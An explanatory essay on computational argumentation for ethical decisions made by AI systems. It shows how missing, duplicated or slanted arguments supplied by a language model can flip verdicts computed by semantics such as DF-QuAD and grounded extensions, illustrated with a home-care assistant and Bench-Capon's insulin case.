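# Missing and one-sided arguments when language models supply the reasons for ethical decisions

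## How does a system turn a model's arguments into an ethical verdict?

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasons as a graph. Each node is an argument, each edge means that one argument counts against another (or, in some versions, for it), and a fixed mathematical rule determines which arguments to accept. For most of the field's history, people wrote the arguments or wrote the rules from which a program derived them. Large language models can produce arguments with less human effort. Since about 2024, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes the arguments for and against a claim, and the mathematical rule determines whether to accept the claim.

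A graph of arguments and a known rule let anyone inspect, recompute and dispute an ethical verdict. A language model's direct answer is harder to check, because the reasons printed with it may not be the ones that produced it. But the rule uses only the arguments it receives. If the model omits a decisive reason, or gives stronger arguments for the side it was already biased towards, the verdict can be wrong even when the computation is correct.

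Suppose a home-care assistant, software that tracks a patient's medicines, detects that he has stopped taking a drug. He has asked it to keep this secret, and it must decide whether to tell his daughter. The danger of missed doses is an argument for telling her, and his request is an argument against. Formal methods for turning these two arguments into a yes or no differ in what else they need as input.

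### Attack and acceptance

Most current work starts from a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments together with a relation that specifies which argument attacks which. It ignores the arguments' wording and plausibility. A *semantics* is a rule for computing which arguments to accept from the framework, and the most cautious of the standard ones yields the *grounded extension*. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) gives the usual procedure for computing it. The procedure starts with the empty set and adds every argument that has no attacker. It then adds every argument that the set defends, meaning that each of its attackers is attacked by some member of the set, and repeats this step until there is nothing new to add. The result is unique, and no argument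 in it attacks another.

The assistant's two arguments, "tell her, because missed doses endanger him" and "keep quiet, because he asked for confidence", recommend incompatible actions, so each attacks the other. Because both are attacked, the first step adds no argument and the grounded extension is empty. That result is reasonable for a cautious rule, but it doesn't help a system that must either speak or stay silent.

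Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at Liverpool, thought moral and legal disputes typically look like this, and that people resolve them by ranking values. In his example, two people argue about income tax, one for the sake of equality and the other to reward enterprise. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound and still not change position. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* therefore adds three things to Dung's graph: a set of values, a function that assigns a value to each argument, and a preference ordering over the values. Argument A *defeats* argument B if A attacks B and B's value does not rank above A's. An attack therefore succeeds whenever the two arguments share a value or their values have not been ranked against each other. Later work, such as *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), calls the ordering an *audience*. Removing the failed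 attacks leaves an ordinary Dung framework, whose grounded extension can be computed as before.

If safety ranks above confidentiality, the attack from confidentiality fails and the assistant tells the daughter; with the opposite ranking, it keeps quiet. In a graph this small, the ranking alone decides the answer, and one might wonder what the formalism adds.

It contributes more when the graph is larger, as Bench-Capon's main example shows. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own, enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and uses some of hers. Six arguments bear on whether he was justified:

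- (a) A person may use someone else's property to save his own life. (life)
- (b) Whoever infringes property rights must compensate the owner. (property)
- (c) Nobody should die because he is too poor to pay. (life)
- (d) Starvation is not a recognised defence against theft. (property)
- (e) Hal is endangering Carla's life by using her insulin. (life)
- (f) Nobody should save his own life by endangering another's. (life)

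Arguments (b) and (e) attack (a), which attacks (d) and (f). Both (d) and (f) attack (c), and (c) attacks (b). Argument (b) attacks (e) because replacing the insulin removes the danger to Carla.

If life ranks above property, (b)'s attack on (e) fails, so (e) has no successful attacker and is accepted first. It defeats (a), so (d) and (f) are accepted, and (f) defeats (c), so (b) is accepted too. If property ranks above life, (b) and (d) are accepted immediately, and (b) defeats (a), so (f) is also accepted. Arguments (b), (d) and (f) survive under both rankings, so people who disagree about life and property should still agree that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it. (Bench-Capon uses a slightly different semantics, the preferred extension, but the two coincide here.) However, this conclusion depends on someone having thought of (e) and included it in the graph.

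### Strengths instead of acceptance

Systems built on language models mostly use a different framework, the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). In a QBAF, arguments can support as well as attack each other, and each argument has a *base score*, a number between 0 and 1 for how strong it is on its own. The semantics then computes a *strength*, also between 0 and 1, that accounts for the argument's attackers and supporters.

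The most common semantics for the purpose is DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"). It first combines the strengths of all the attackers of an argument into one number, and does the same for the supporters. For strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$ the combination is

$$F(v_1, \dots, v_n) = 1 - (1 - v_1)(1 - v_2)\cdots(1 - v_n),$$

and it is 0 if there are none. Write $v_a$ for the combined attack, $v_s$ for the combined support and $v_0$ for the base score. The final strength is

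$$\sigma = v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) \quad \text{if } v_s \ge v_a,$$

$$\sigma = v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) \quad \text{if } v_a > v_s.$$

If support exceeds attack, the argument's strength moves towards 1 by a share of the remaining distance equal to the excess. If attack exceeds support, it moves towards 0 in the same way.

For the assistant, the claim "tell her" starts at a strength of 0.5. "Missed doses endanger him" supports it with 0.7, and "he asked for confidence" attacks it with 0.6. The support exceeds the attack by 0.1, so the claim rises by that fraction of the 0.5 left between it and the top of the scale. Its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the system tells her.

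When the graph has several layers, the system calculates strengths from the outermost arguments inwards. If another argument with strength 0.5 attacked the appeal to confidence, the appeal's strength would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 before it counted against the claim, and the claim would end with a strength of 0.7.

When DF-QuAD combines the arguments on one side, each extra argument adds strength, however weak it is. Three supporting arguments of strength 0.4 each combine to 0.784, which beats a single attacking argument of 0.7. Whether three weak reasons should outweigh one strong reason is a moral question, but DF-QuAD's formula fixes the answer in advance.

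### The four stages, and who does what

Han and colleagues reviewed existing ways of combining language models with formal argumentation and found a common four-stage workflow: constructing the arguments and their relations, assessing how acceptable each argument is, applying the semantics, and turning the result into a decision. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues designed the standard example, ArgLLM, to check factual claims (*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, 2024).

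The language model handles construction. ArgLLM prompts it for arguments for and against the claim, and can then ask for arguments for and against each of those. The designer sets the width and depth of the tree, and the model writes all the arguments in it. In one of Freedman and colleagues' illustrations, the claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model supports the claim by stating that the works were once controversial, and begins its argument against the claim by noting the lack of precise historical records. The *argument set* is all the arguments, with their attacks and supports, that the formal rule will receive for this decision. The *generator* is the person or system that writes the argument set. In the patient's case, the argument set is the two sentences about missed doses and confidence.

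The language model also assesses the arguments. In ArgLLM, it gives each argument a base score without any training for the task, while the claim itself starts at a neutral 0.5 in the configuration that Han and colleagues tested. In the Kepler example, the support gets 0.85 and the attack 0.70. Each argument's single score has to reflect both its soundness and its relevance to its target. Han and colleagues' own method for debates, Qnt-Arg, scores soundness and relevance separately.

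Freedman and colleagues concede that the strength of an argument is quite subjective and that human raters would probably disagree widely. They therefore judge the strength scores by results, using a task where the right answers are known. If the verdicts on factual claims come out well, they consider the scores good enough. This is sensible for the Kepler claim, but the case of the patient and his daughter has no known right answer, so there is no comparable check on the scores of 0.7 and 0.6.

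Other methods don't ask the model at this point. ArgRAG, a fact-checking system, gives every retrieved piece of evidence the same starting number, and some designs rely on explicit priorities between sources. Qnt-Arg, by contrast, replaces the claim's neutral 0.5 with a model's direct estimate of the answer. In the running example, that choice could decide the verdict. If the estimate for "tell her" were 0.4, the same two arguments would raise it only to 0.46 and the assistant would keep the secret, as it would with any starting number below about 0.44.

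The third stage is a formal calculation without a language model, so the same graph with the same numbers always gives the same strength. The designer still has to choose a rule for the calculation. Han and colleagues also describe quadratic energy semantics, which adds strengths instead of multiplying them and damps small differences. It gives "tell her" a strength of about 0.505, compared with 0.55 under DF-QuAD. With a neutral start and one argument on each side, both rules favour the side with the higher score.

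In the last stage, ArgLLM compares the claim's strength with a threshold of 0.5. Freedman and colleagues say they neither validated nor tuned this value, which suits a true-or-false task. Han and colleagues count a strength of exactly 0.5 as a yes, and a neutral claim with no arguments stays at exactly 0.5. In that case, an assistant would disclose a secret if its claim were "tell her" but not if it were "keep the secret". Some methods instead give the accepted evidence to a language model, which makes the final decision, so the formal result is only advisory.

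In ArgLLM, the language model supplies the reasons and their weights, and the formal rule sets the arithmetic and the cut-off. People can influence the result by editing the graph. Freedman and colleagues prove that certain edits, such as adding a supporter or altering a base score, shift the result in a predictable direction. If the doctor raised the score of the patient's request from 0.6 to 0.8, the strength would drop to 0.45 and the verdict would flip. This is an advantage over arguing with a chatbot, but only if somebody looks at the graph before the assistant answers.

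Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of claims adapted from question-answering benchmarks, one of them medical, and found it roughly as accurate as asking the model directly or having the model reason step by step. Han and colleagues tested ArgLLM on predicting the outcomes of debates, where it did worse than asking the model directly. Neither group tested it on ethical decisions.

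### What exists for ethical decisions

No one appears to have tested the full ArgLLM design on ethical cases. Most researchers who apply formal argumentation to ethics get the reasons from sources other than a language model. Those who do use a language model have either not built the system or not used a formal semantics to decide what to do.

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a care robot whose patient refuses medication that would probably help. The robot must decide whether to try to persuade him or respect the refusal. Experts write the rules, and no language model writes any of the arguments. One rule, for example, is to give the medicine when the risk is high and the principle of beneficence is assumed. The ethical principles enter as assumptions that other arguments can attack, and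 the facts of the case carry weights: 0.7 for the risk of harm and 0.9 for the patient's reluctance. Without weights, the system returns two coherent positions, one that keeps beneficence and one that keeps autonomy, and leaves the choice open. With weights, it can also tolerate some inconsistency, up to a limit the user sets, and it reports how much inconsistency each position involves. In the worked scenario it slightly favours not giving the medicine, and a human operator can overrule it. Baldi and colleagues implemented the system in a logic-programming tool, but the paper demonstrates it only on this scenario.

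*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) builds on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, according to which an action is permissible if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would justify it. One of its motivating situations is a home assistant disclosing sensitive information. For each person affected, a function gives how far the action promotes or violates each of that person's values, and every effect above the person's threshold becomes a separate argument for or against acting. The framework compares these arguments one against one and ignores their number, because Scanlon does not allow small complaints from many people to add up against a grave complaint from one. This conflicts directly with DF-QuAD, where three arguments of 0.4 outweigh one of 0.7. A designer who picks a semantics for convenience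 therefore takes a side on whether small complaints can add up, perhaps without noticing. The paper illustrates the framework only with a worked domestic example, and the reasons again come from the value functions, not from a model.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Luxembourg, reports more testing. It extends an earlier design called Jiminy, a moral advisor that weighs the arguments of several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. In Alcaraz's version, such advisors supervise a program that learns by trial and error. They use argumentation to decide whether a norm applies in the situation at hand, so a good enough reason can suspend a speed limit. Writing out all the exceptions by hand does not scale, so Alcaraz adds an algorithm that extracts arguments and their relations from data. The thesis tests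 the supervised learner in simulated taxi environments and the extraction algorithm on classification datasets. The algorithm does generate arguments in a sense, but it can only find those based on attributes recorded in the data. A language model has no such list of attributes, so its omissions are harder to anticipate.

*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) proposes that people and language models hold *inquiry dialogues*, in which they build a set of arguments together and neither tries to win. The dialogues are based on argument schemes, which are templates such as "doing this achieves that goal and so promotes that value". Each scheme has a list of critical questions for challenging the argument, such as whether the action demotes some other value. In an invented example, a model acting as a travel assistant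 offers beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, supplies the ethically relevant argument by citing an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai.

The proposal aims for a formal guarantee that a dialogue will establish a claim exactly when the claim follows from everything the participants believe. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues say this requires participants to be honest and to be exhaustive in putting forward whatever the rules of the dialogue permit. They find these assumptions reasonable given the shared aim, but one cannot assume that a language model will be exhaustive. The paper is a research roadmap with made-up dialogues, and it tests no system.

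In CHAL, the framework Giovannelli and Kent (2026) present in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, language models write all the material. Several agents, each with its own view of what counts as knowledge, hold structured beliefs made up of assumptions, evidence and claims, and attack one another's beliefs. The strength of an agent's thesis is the average strength of its claims multiplied by $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of claims. The formula is designed to favor theses with more claims. A thesis with one claim can never exceed 0.5, while four claims averaging 0.8 give 0.64. Another model adjudicates, scoring the exchanges for logic and for ethics, according to an ethical system that the user selects. Giovannelli and Kent varied the components and found that the adjudicator's value system influenced the direction of the debates. Their experiments test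 how beliefs change in a debate, but CHAL does not output a decision about what to do, and a language model does the ethical scoring.

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026), from the Aithos Research Foundation in Amsterdam, describes a procedure for testing how well a model justifies its moral verdicts. A companion paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), calls it an "architecture" that evaluates whether a model's justification survives critical scrutiny. A model first gives its verdict on a moral dilemma. A second model identifies the argument scheme behind the verdict and poses the matching critical questions, the first model answers them, and two judge models grade the answers. Unlike an ArgLLM pipeline, the procedure uses no argument graph or semantics, and the verdict comes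 before the arguments are examined.

The test covered nine models and 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. The judges found an outright failure on at least one criterion in 18.2 percent of the graded defences, mostly because the model gave too little reason for its conclusion and hardly ever because what it said was irrelevant. Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning a model produced before its verdict with the justification it then wrote for a reader. For every model whose reasoning they could read, the two followed different argument schemes on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, and the justifications emphasised consequences more.

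That last result matters for any pipeline that asks a model for arguments, because what the model writes for display may differ in kind from what it reasoned with. The model's own verdicts are a poor fallback. Libert and colleagues gave the same nine models three simulated workplace dilemmas and reworded them without changing anything morally relevant. At a single level of stakes, the rewording alone changed how often one model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. A formal semantics removes that kind of instability from the third stage of the workflow, but a reworded prompt could still produce different arguments in the first stage.

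## Why can a correct computation certify a wrong verdict?

The grounded extension defends its members against every attack in the graph, but not against attacks the graph omits. Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2014), in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, note that Dung's framework "assumes that a set of arguments is given". Bench-Capon's paper on value-based frameworks, *Persuasion in Practical Argument*, assumes throughout that the people in a dispute agree on which arguments to consider. When a language model writes the arguments, the computation does not check either assumption.

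### One more argument

Deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. Argumentation semantics lack this property. One new argument can remove old ones from the accepted set, so acceptance is always provisional. This is deliberate, since people also withdraw conclusions when they learn something new.

Suppose the patient stopped taking his drug because his doctor told him to, and the model that wrote the arguments left this out. DF-QuAD correctly computes a strength of 0.55 for "Tell her", so the assistant tells the daughter. If we add "his doctor told him to stop", with a base score of 0.9, as an attack on "missed doses endanger him", the strength of the attacked argument falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.07. The appeal to confidentiality still attacks "Tell her" with a strength of 0.6, so attack exceeds support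 by 0.53. DF-QuAD, again correctly, now computes a strength of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.235 for "Tell her", so the assistant stays silent.

The same thing happens in a value-based framework. If safety ranks above confidentiality and the doctor's instruction is missing, the grounded extension contains only "tell her". The instruction is a fact, and *Persuasion in Practical Argument* treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, on the grounds that denying facts is wishful thinking. Once added, the instruction therefore defeats "tell her" under any ranking. No undefeated argument then attacks "keep quiet", so the grounded extension contains the doctor's instruction and "keep quiet". Someone comparing the two verdicts might think the designer had reversed the ranking of values, when the first framework was only missing a fact.

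An omission can also distort what people seem to disagree about. In the insulin case, people who ranked life first and people who ranked property first agreed that Hal had to replace what he took. Bench-Capon then makes Carla a pharmacist who needs no insulin herself, which removes argument (e), that Hal endangers her life. Those who rank life first now accept (a) and (c) and conclude that Hal owes nothing, while those who rank property first accept (b), (d) and (f) and conclude that he must pay. If Carla were diabetic but a model had failed to mention the danger to her, the graph would wrongly show the two groups' values leading them to different verdicts.

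The correction may also be wrong. If the doctor's instruction was about a different drug, and that argument also gets 0.9, the instruction falls to 0.09, the danger of missed doses recovers to 0.637, and "tell her" ends at about 0.52, so the assistant again tells her. If nobody knows which drug the doctor meant, the value-based version has two factual arguments that attack each other. No ranking of values can decide between them, and the grounded extension is empty. Bench-Capon advises settling the facts in such cases before trying to persuade anyone about values. Some frameworks can mark an argument as uncertain, but only if somebody has thought of it.

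### Which omissions matter

In 2010 Ringo Baumann and Gerhard Brewka asked more generally what a framework can be made to accept by adding arguments to it. They called the enlarged framework an *expansion*. In a *normal* expansion, every new attack involves at least one new argument, so the attacks among the old arguments don't change. A normal expansion is *strong* if no old argument attacks a new one, and *weak* if no new argument attacks an old one.

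Their central theorem shows that, for any set of arguments that do not attack one another, some strong expansion gets the whole set accepted. A single new argument is enough, provided it attacks everything outside the set. *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* (Baumann, Doutre and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to further semantics. In the assistant's case, the doctor's instruction is such an argument for "keep quiet", and "He agreed last year that his daughter should know" would be one for "tell her". The graph alone can't show which verdict would be accepted if no arguments were missing.

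The assistant's conclusions will still be consistent, however much the model leaves out. If two arguments conflict, none of the standard semantics puts both in the same extension, no matter how the framework is expanded, so the assistant will never conclude that it should both tell the daughter and keep quiet.

Prakken (2023), in *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics*, points out that the theorem assumes the required attack is available. Once arguments have premises and inference steps, some can't be attacked, such as one that deduces its conclusion from premises nobody may question. Dung's graphs can't represent the difference between these arguments and ones that can be attacked. This caveat matters for a system that checks arithmetic, but it offers little protection in ethics, where most arguments rest on a presumption that usually holds. For example, "Missed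 doses endanger him" presumes that he is still supposed to take the drug. Prakken also notes that in natural-language debates people can often say and challenge anything.

Cayrol and colleagues work out how adding one argument affects the grounded extension. An accepted argument stays accepted unless a chain with an odd number of attacks leads to it from the new argument. If the new argument attacks no accepted argument, all previously accepted arguments stay accepted. Omitting another objection to an already rejected argument therefore changes no verdict. The same is true of omitting an objection that an unattacked argument already attacks.

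When the extension is empty, adding an unattacked argument breaks the deadlock if it attacks one of the deadlocked arguments. For example, without a ranking of values, "tell her" and "keep quiet" block each other until the doctor's instruction is added. A new argument can also empty the extension. Cayrol and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the new argument attacks every unattacked argument and is itself attacked. Suppose safety ranks first and the new argument is "if she confronts him, he may stop his other drugs as well", which also concerns safety. This argument and "tell her" attack each other, so neither is accepted and the system no longer has an answer.

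In that example, an argument changes the outcome without being accepted itself. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) tests semantics against a principle called reference independence, modelled on the economist's requirement that a preference between two options should not depend on which other options are available. Dung's semantics and most of the others the paper evaluates violate this principle, and the paper traces the violations to expansions that create cycles of attacks. Some reversals are rational, and the doctor's instruction, for example, should change the assistant's verdict. But a language model can easily produce weak objections, and some of them can unsettle a verdict without being accepted. Baumann and colleagues note that under the stable semantics, in which the accepted arguments must attack all the others, adding one self-defeating argument can leave no extension.

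Under the grounded semantics and several others, every argument accepted before a weak expansion stays accepted after it. But Baumann and colleagues describe weak expansions as more of an academic exercise, because people who add arguments to a debate usually want to attack existing ones.

The omissions to worry about are therefore a missing attack on an accepted argument, if nothing answers it, and a missing defence of the losing side. Under the grounded semantics, a missing attack can change the verdict on an argument several steps away. One of Baumann and colleagues' examples has five arguments: *e* attacks *d*, *d* attacks both *b* and *c*, and both of those attack *a*. Here *e*, *b* and *c* are accepted, and *d* and *a* are rejected. Adding one attack on *e* reverses all five verdicts, whereas answering *b* and *c* directly would take two attacks. So a reviewer who looked only for missing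 replies to *b* and *c* could overlook the smallest change that would get *a* accepted.

Under DF-QuAD, by contrast, almost every added argument moves the final number a little, though its effect never grows, and usually shrinks, at each layer it passes through. The verdict changes only if that number crosses 0.5. In the original graph, an omitted attack on "missed doses endanger him" would flip the verdict if its score were above about 0.14. A second direct objection to telling the daughter would need a score above 0.25. An omitted reason in favour of telling her couldn't flip the verdict, since it would add to the side that has already won.

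### Slant with nothing missing

A model can include every relevant consideration and still bias the verdict by counting one of them twice. Suppose it writes "missed doses endanger him" and "skipping his medicine puts his health at risk", and gives both a score of 0.7. These are the same reason, but DF-QuAD combines them as if they were independent. The support becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, and the claim's score rises from 0.55 to 0.655.

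Here the repetition only strengthens the existing verdict. If the model instead restates the appeal to confidentiality, the weaker reason outweighs the stronger one because it is counted twice. The combined attack is 0.84, the claim ends at 0.43, and the assistant stays silent.

How much repeating an argument distorts the result depends on the semantics. Under DF-QuAD, combined support can't exceed 1, so the claim's strength can't exceed 0.7 while the attack stays at 0.6. Quadratic energy semantics has no such limit. A single restatement of the danger raises the claim's strength from 0.505 to about 0.695, and further copies push it towards 1. Under grounded semantics, exact copies have no effect on the other arguments, because a duplicate with the same attackers and targets as the original always gets the same status.

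Researchers in formal argumentation know about this problem. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues observe in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments* that arguments often overlap. Amgoud and David, in *An Adjustment Function for Dealing with Similarities*, treat similarity as redundancy and add a function that reduces the strengths of attackers according to how similar they are. If the assistant's designer applied the same idea to supporters and rated the two sentences about missed doses as identical, the claim's strength would return to 0.55. This repair needs a reliable measure of similarity, and DF-QuAD has no input for one. Exact repetition is easy to catch, but it is harder to decide whether "his condition will worsen" and "he may end up in hospital" are one reason or two.

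Changing the base scores is an even simpler way to flip the verdict, since the arguments and the graph stay the same. If the danger of missed doses gets 0.6 and his request for confidentiality gets 0.7, instead of the other way round, the claim ends at 0.45. Such scores are subjective enough that few people could call either assignment an error.

Averaging repeated scores reduces random error, but it makes a systematic bias more decisive. Suppose a careful assessor would score the danger at 0.7 and the request at 0.6, and the model's scores scatter independently around those values with a standard deviation of 0.1. One round of scoring then gives the wrong verdict about 24 percent of the time, and averaging 25 independent rounds reduces that to roughly 1 in 5,000. Now suppose the model is also biased towards silence, so that its scores average 0.62 for the danger and 0.68 for the request.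 A single round then gives the right verdict about a third of the time, and the average of 25 rounds does so less than 2 percent of the time.

There is evidence that models slant their arguments, and a bias in how they score arguments can have the same effect even if they favour neither side. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o, by giving them the arguments of several debates as plain dialogue and having them rank the arguments by strength. It compared their rankings with those computed from the full graph by a method closely related to DF-QuAD. With a simple prompt, the average correlation was only 0.11. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46 on a set of online debates and 0.35 on the jury drama *Twelve Angry Men*. The rankings also depended on an argument's length and its position in the debate.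 Ranking a whole debate is a different task from scoring one argument, and these models are now old. But if a pipeline always presents the supporting argument first, a position bias would favour the same side every time.

The formal stage preserves such a tilt. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, show that DF-QuAD and three related semantics are monotonic in the base scores, at least on graphs without cycles. (Monotonicity in logic is a different property, which concerns added premises.) Raising an argument's base score never lowers the claim's strength if the argument's only route to the claim is a direct support, and never raises it if the only route is a direct attack. This makes the effects of a user's edits predictable, but it also means that an inflated score never weakens the side it favours.

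### "Garbage in, garbage out"

An obvious objection is that this problem is not specific to argumentation. Every method gives bad answers on bad inputs, so the error comes from the language model rather than the semantics.

Debate experiments by Han and colleagues support the view that the fault lies in what goes into the calculation. Across six datasets, ArgLLM predicted outcomes with about 65 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for simply asking the model and 78 percent for Han and colleagues' own method, Qnt-Arg. The two argumentation methods use essentially the same semantics, so the gap of about 13 percentage points between them came from their inputs. Qnt-Arg builds and scores the arguments differently and gives the claim a different starting score. Accuracy falls when that starting score is a neutral 0.5 instead of a model's estimate.

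But "garbage" is a misleading word for the inputs in the patient's case, because he did ask for confidence, both sentences about his health are reasonable things to write, and a score of 0.6 is no more absurd than 0.7. A reviewer who checked each item separately could approve all of them and still get the wrong verdict, because the defect is in how the items were selected, counted or balanced.

The slogan also understates the role of the formal stage, which does more than pass its inputs along. Anyone can still trace the 0.55 back to the two scores, and a doctor who sees the graph can add her instruction. Her objection then has a definite place in the graph and, given the scores, a definite effect.

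This only helps people who already know what is missing. Yin and colleagues developed an algorithm that calculates how sensitive a claim's strength is to each edge's weight and adjusts the weights until the claim reaches the strength the user wants. It worked well on synthetic graphs. In the patient's case, a user who felt that the assistant should stay silent could reduce the weight of the support from 1 to 0.8. The support would then count as 0.56, the claim would end at 0.48, and the verdict would be right. But the doctor's instruction would still be missing, and the lower weight could produce a wrong answer for a later patient whose missed doses are dangerous.

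Bench-Capon gives rules for choosing which arguments to add to a dispute. A disputant who dislikes an argument's status can use them to decide where to attack, and what value the new argument should have, to change that status instead of conceding. This is fair between two people because the opponent can use the same rules. When one model writes both sides, there may be no opponent, and a slanted model can produce the same result unintentionally.

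The appearance of rigour might also make people trust a verdict more than its inputs justify. A number like 0.55 looks like a measurement, and the theorems behind the semantics are sound. A graph draws attention to the arguments it contains and shows no gap where one is missing. This effect on trust is a conjecture, and testing it would require showing people the same verdict and reasons with and without the formal apparatus.

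## What counts as a missing consideration?

The verdict was wrong because the patient's graph lacked his doctor's instruction to stop the drug. The graph also lacked the colour of the tablets and almost everything else about the family, but those gaps are not faults. Measuring omissions therefore requires a rule for which absences count. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, hold that an artificial moral assistant should give its user all the moral considerations necessary for an informed decision. In that spirit, an *omission* is the absence from the argument set of a consideration that bears on the decision. Five kinds of things can be absent, and they need different repairs.

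### A reason, a person, a rebuttal, a fact, an admission

In the simplest case, the model leaves out a reason. If it had written about the danger of missed doses but never mentioned the request for confidentiality, it would have left out a reason to stay silent.

A model can also leave out a person, which usually means leaving out several reasons. The daughter appears in the patient's graph only as someone who might hear the news. The graph has no argument about how the news would affect her, or about the fact that she might have to take over his care.

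A missing rebuttal can take either of two forms that the philosopher John Pollock distinguished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) illustrates them with a man who tells you his name is Fritz. If a credible witness says the name is Leopold, that is a *rebutting* defeater, because it supports the opposite conclusion. If you learn that the man is a pathological liar, that is an *undercutting* defeater, because it undermines his word as evidence without supporting any other name. The doctor's instruction is an undercutter. It removes the reason for alarm but is not itself a reason for secrecy. A system that asks a model only for arguments for and against the claim does not ask for undercutters, which attack an argument rather than the claim.

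The instruction is also a fact, and the model may have left it out for one of two reasons. It may have had the medical record but failed to use the instruction to rebut the worry about missed doses. Or it may never have had the record, in which case a better prompt for rebuttals would not have helped.

In that second situation the model should at least have admitted that it didn't know why he had stopped. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found only three that test whether a model can tell when it needs more information. Most studies present a fixed scenario and collect one response, so the model can't ask questions. Nearly all of them also describe the case in a way that picks out the morally relevant features in advance, which Snoswell and colleagues liken to doing 99 percent of the work for the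 model. An argument graph has the same limitation. "We don't know why he stopped" neither supports nor attacks "tell her" in any obvious way, and it becomes useful only if the designer adds another option, such as asking him.

### Missing, decisive and one-sided

Many omissions don't change the verdict. A consideration is *decisive* if adding it would change the verdict under the same semantics and the same ranking of values. Whether it is decisive depends on the rest of the graph. If the patient's request had scored 0.8 instead of 0.6, the assistant would have stayed silent even without the doctor's instruction, so the instruction would not have been decisive.

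Two omissions can also be decisive together even if neither is decisive alone. Suppose the model leaves out two objections to telling the daughter, "he would feel humiliated" and "she would worry", each worth 0.2. Adding either one raises the combined attack from 0.6 to 0.68, which is still below the support of 0.7. Adding both raises it to 0.744, and the claim's strength drops to 0.478. Someone who tested the objections one at a time would judge both harmless.

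*One-sidedness* is a separate fault. It is a systematic advantage for one option, in the number, content or scores of the arguments, that the merits don't explain. A set with two arguments on each side can still lack the doctor's instruction, and a complete set can still score the reasons for silence too highly. Counting the arguments on each side is easy, but it detects neither problem. It can also make a fair set look one-sided, since in some cases nearly all the good reasons are on one side.

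### Everything relevant that you have

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in reasoning about probabilities. In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) imagines a patient, John Jones, who receives penicillin for a streptococcal infection. Almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so Jones will almost certainly recover quickly. But Jones also belongs to a second group, made up of patients who share his exact age, height, weight and so on, together with the rare patients for whom penicillin failed. Almost nobody in this group recovers quickly, so an argument of the same form, with equally true premises, concludes that Jones will almost certainly not recover quickly.

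The usual response to such conflicts is the *requirement of total evidence*, a rule Rudolf Carnap stated in 1950. As Schurz (2025) formulates it in *The requirement of total evidence*, a rational estimate of a hypothesis's probability must take account of all the relevant evidence available to the person making it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap regarded this rule as part of the methodology of induction, which concerns how to apply the logic. The same division fits argumentation, where whoever builds the graph must include everything relevant.

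Schurz reconstructs a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that the rule is beneficial. Suppose you live somewhere with a 20 percent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home is worth 0. Carrying it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so leaving it at home is better. But if the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95 percent and carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 2.8. If it hasn't fallen, the chance is 15 percent and leaving the umbrella at home is still better. These figures imply that the barometer falls on one day in 16, so someone who checks it can expect 2.8/16, or 0.175 a day, while someone who ignores it gets 0.

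Free evidence never lowers the expected value of the best decision, and raises it if some possible finding would change what you do. This result holds only on average, since a particular piece of evidence can mislead. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the circumstances that determine its value, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

Because the requirement covers only available evidence, it helps to assign blame. If the doctor's instruction was in a record that the assistant could read, leaving it out violated the requirement. If nobody had written the instruction down, the assistant didn't leave out any evidence it had. But Schurz also concludes from the proof that one should look for new evidence when it is easy to get, and asking the patient would have been easy.

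Should a designer then have the model write as many arguments as it can? For probabilities, extra material is harmless, because irrelevant evidence leaves the probability unchanged:

$$P(H \mid E_{\text{rel}} \wedge E_{\text{irr}}) = P(H \mid E_{\text{rel}}).$$

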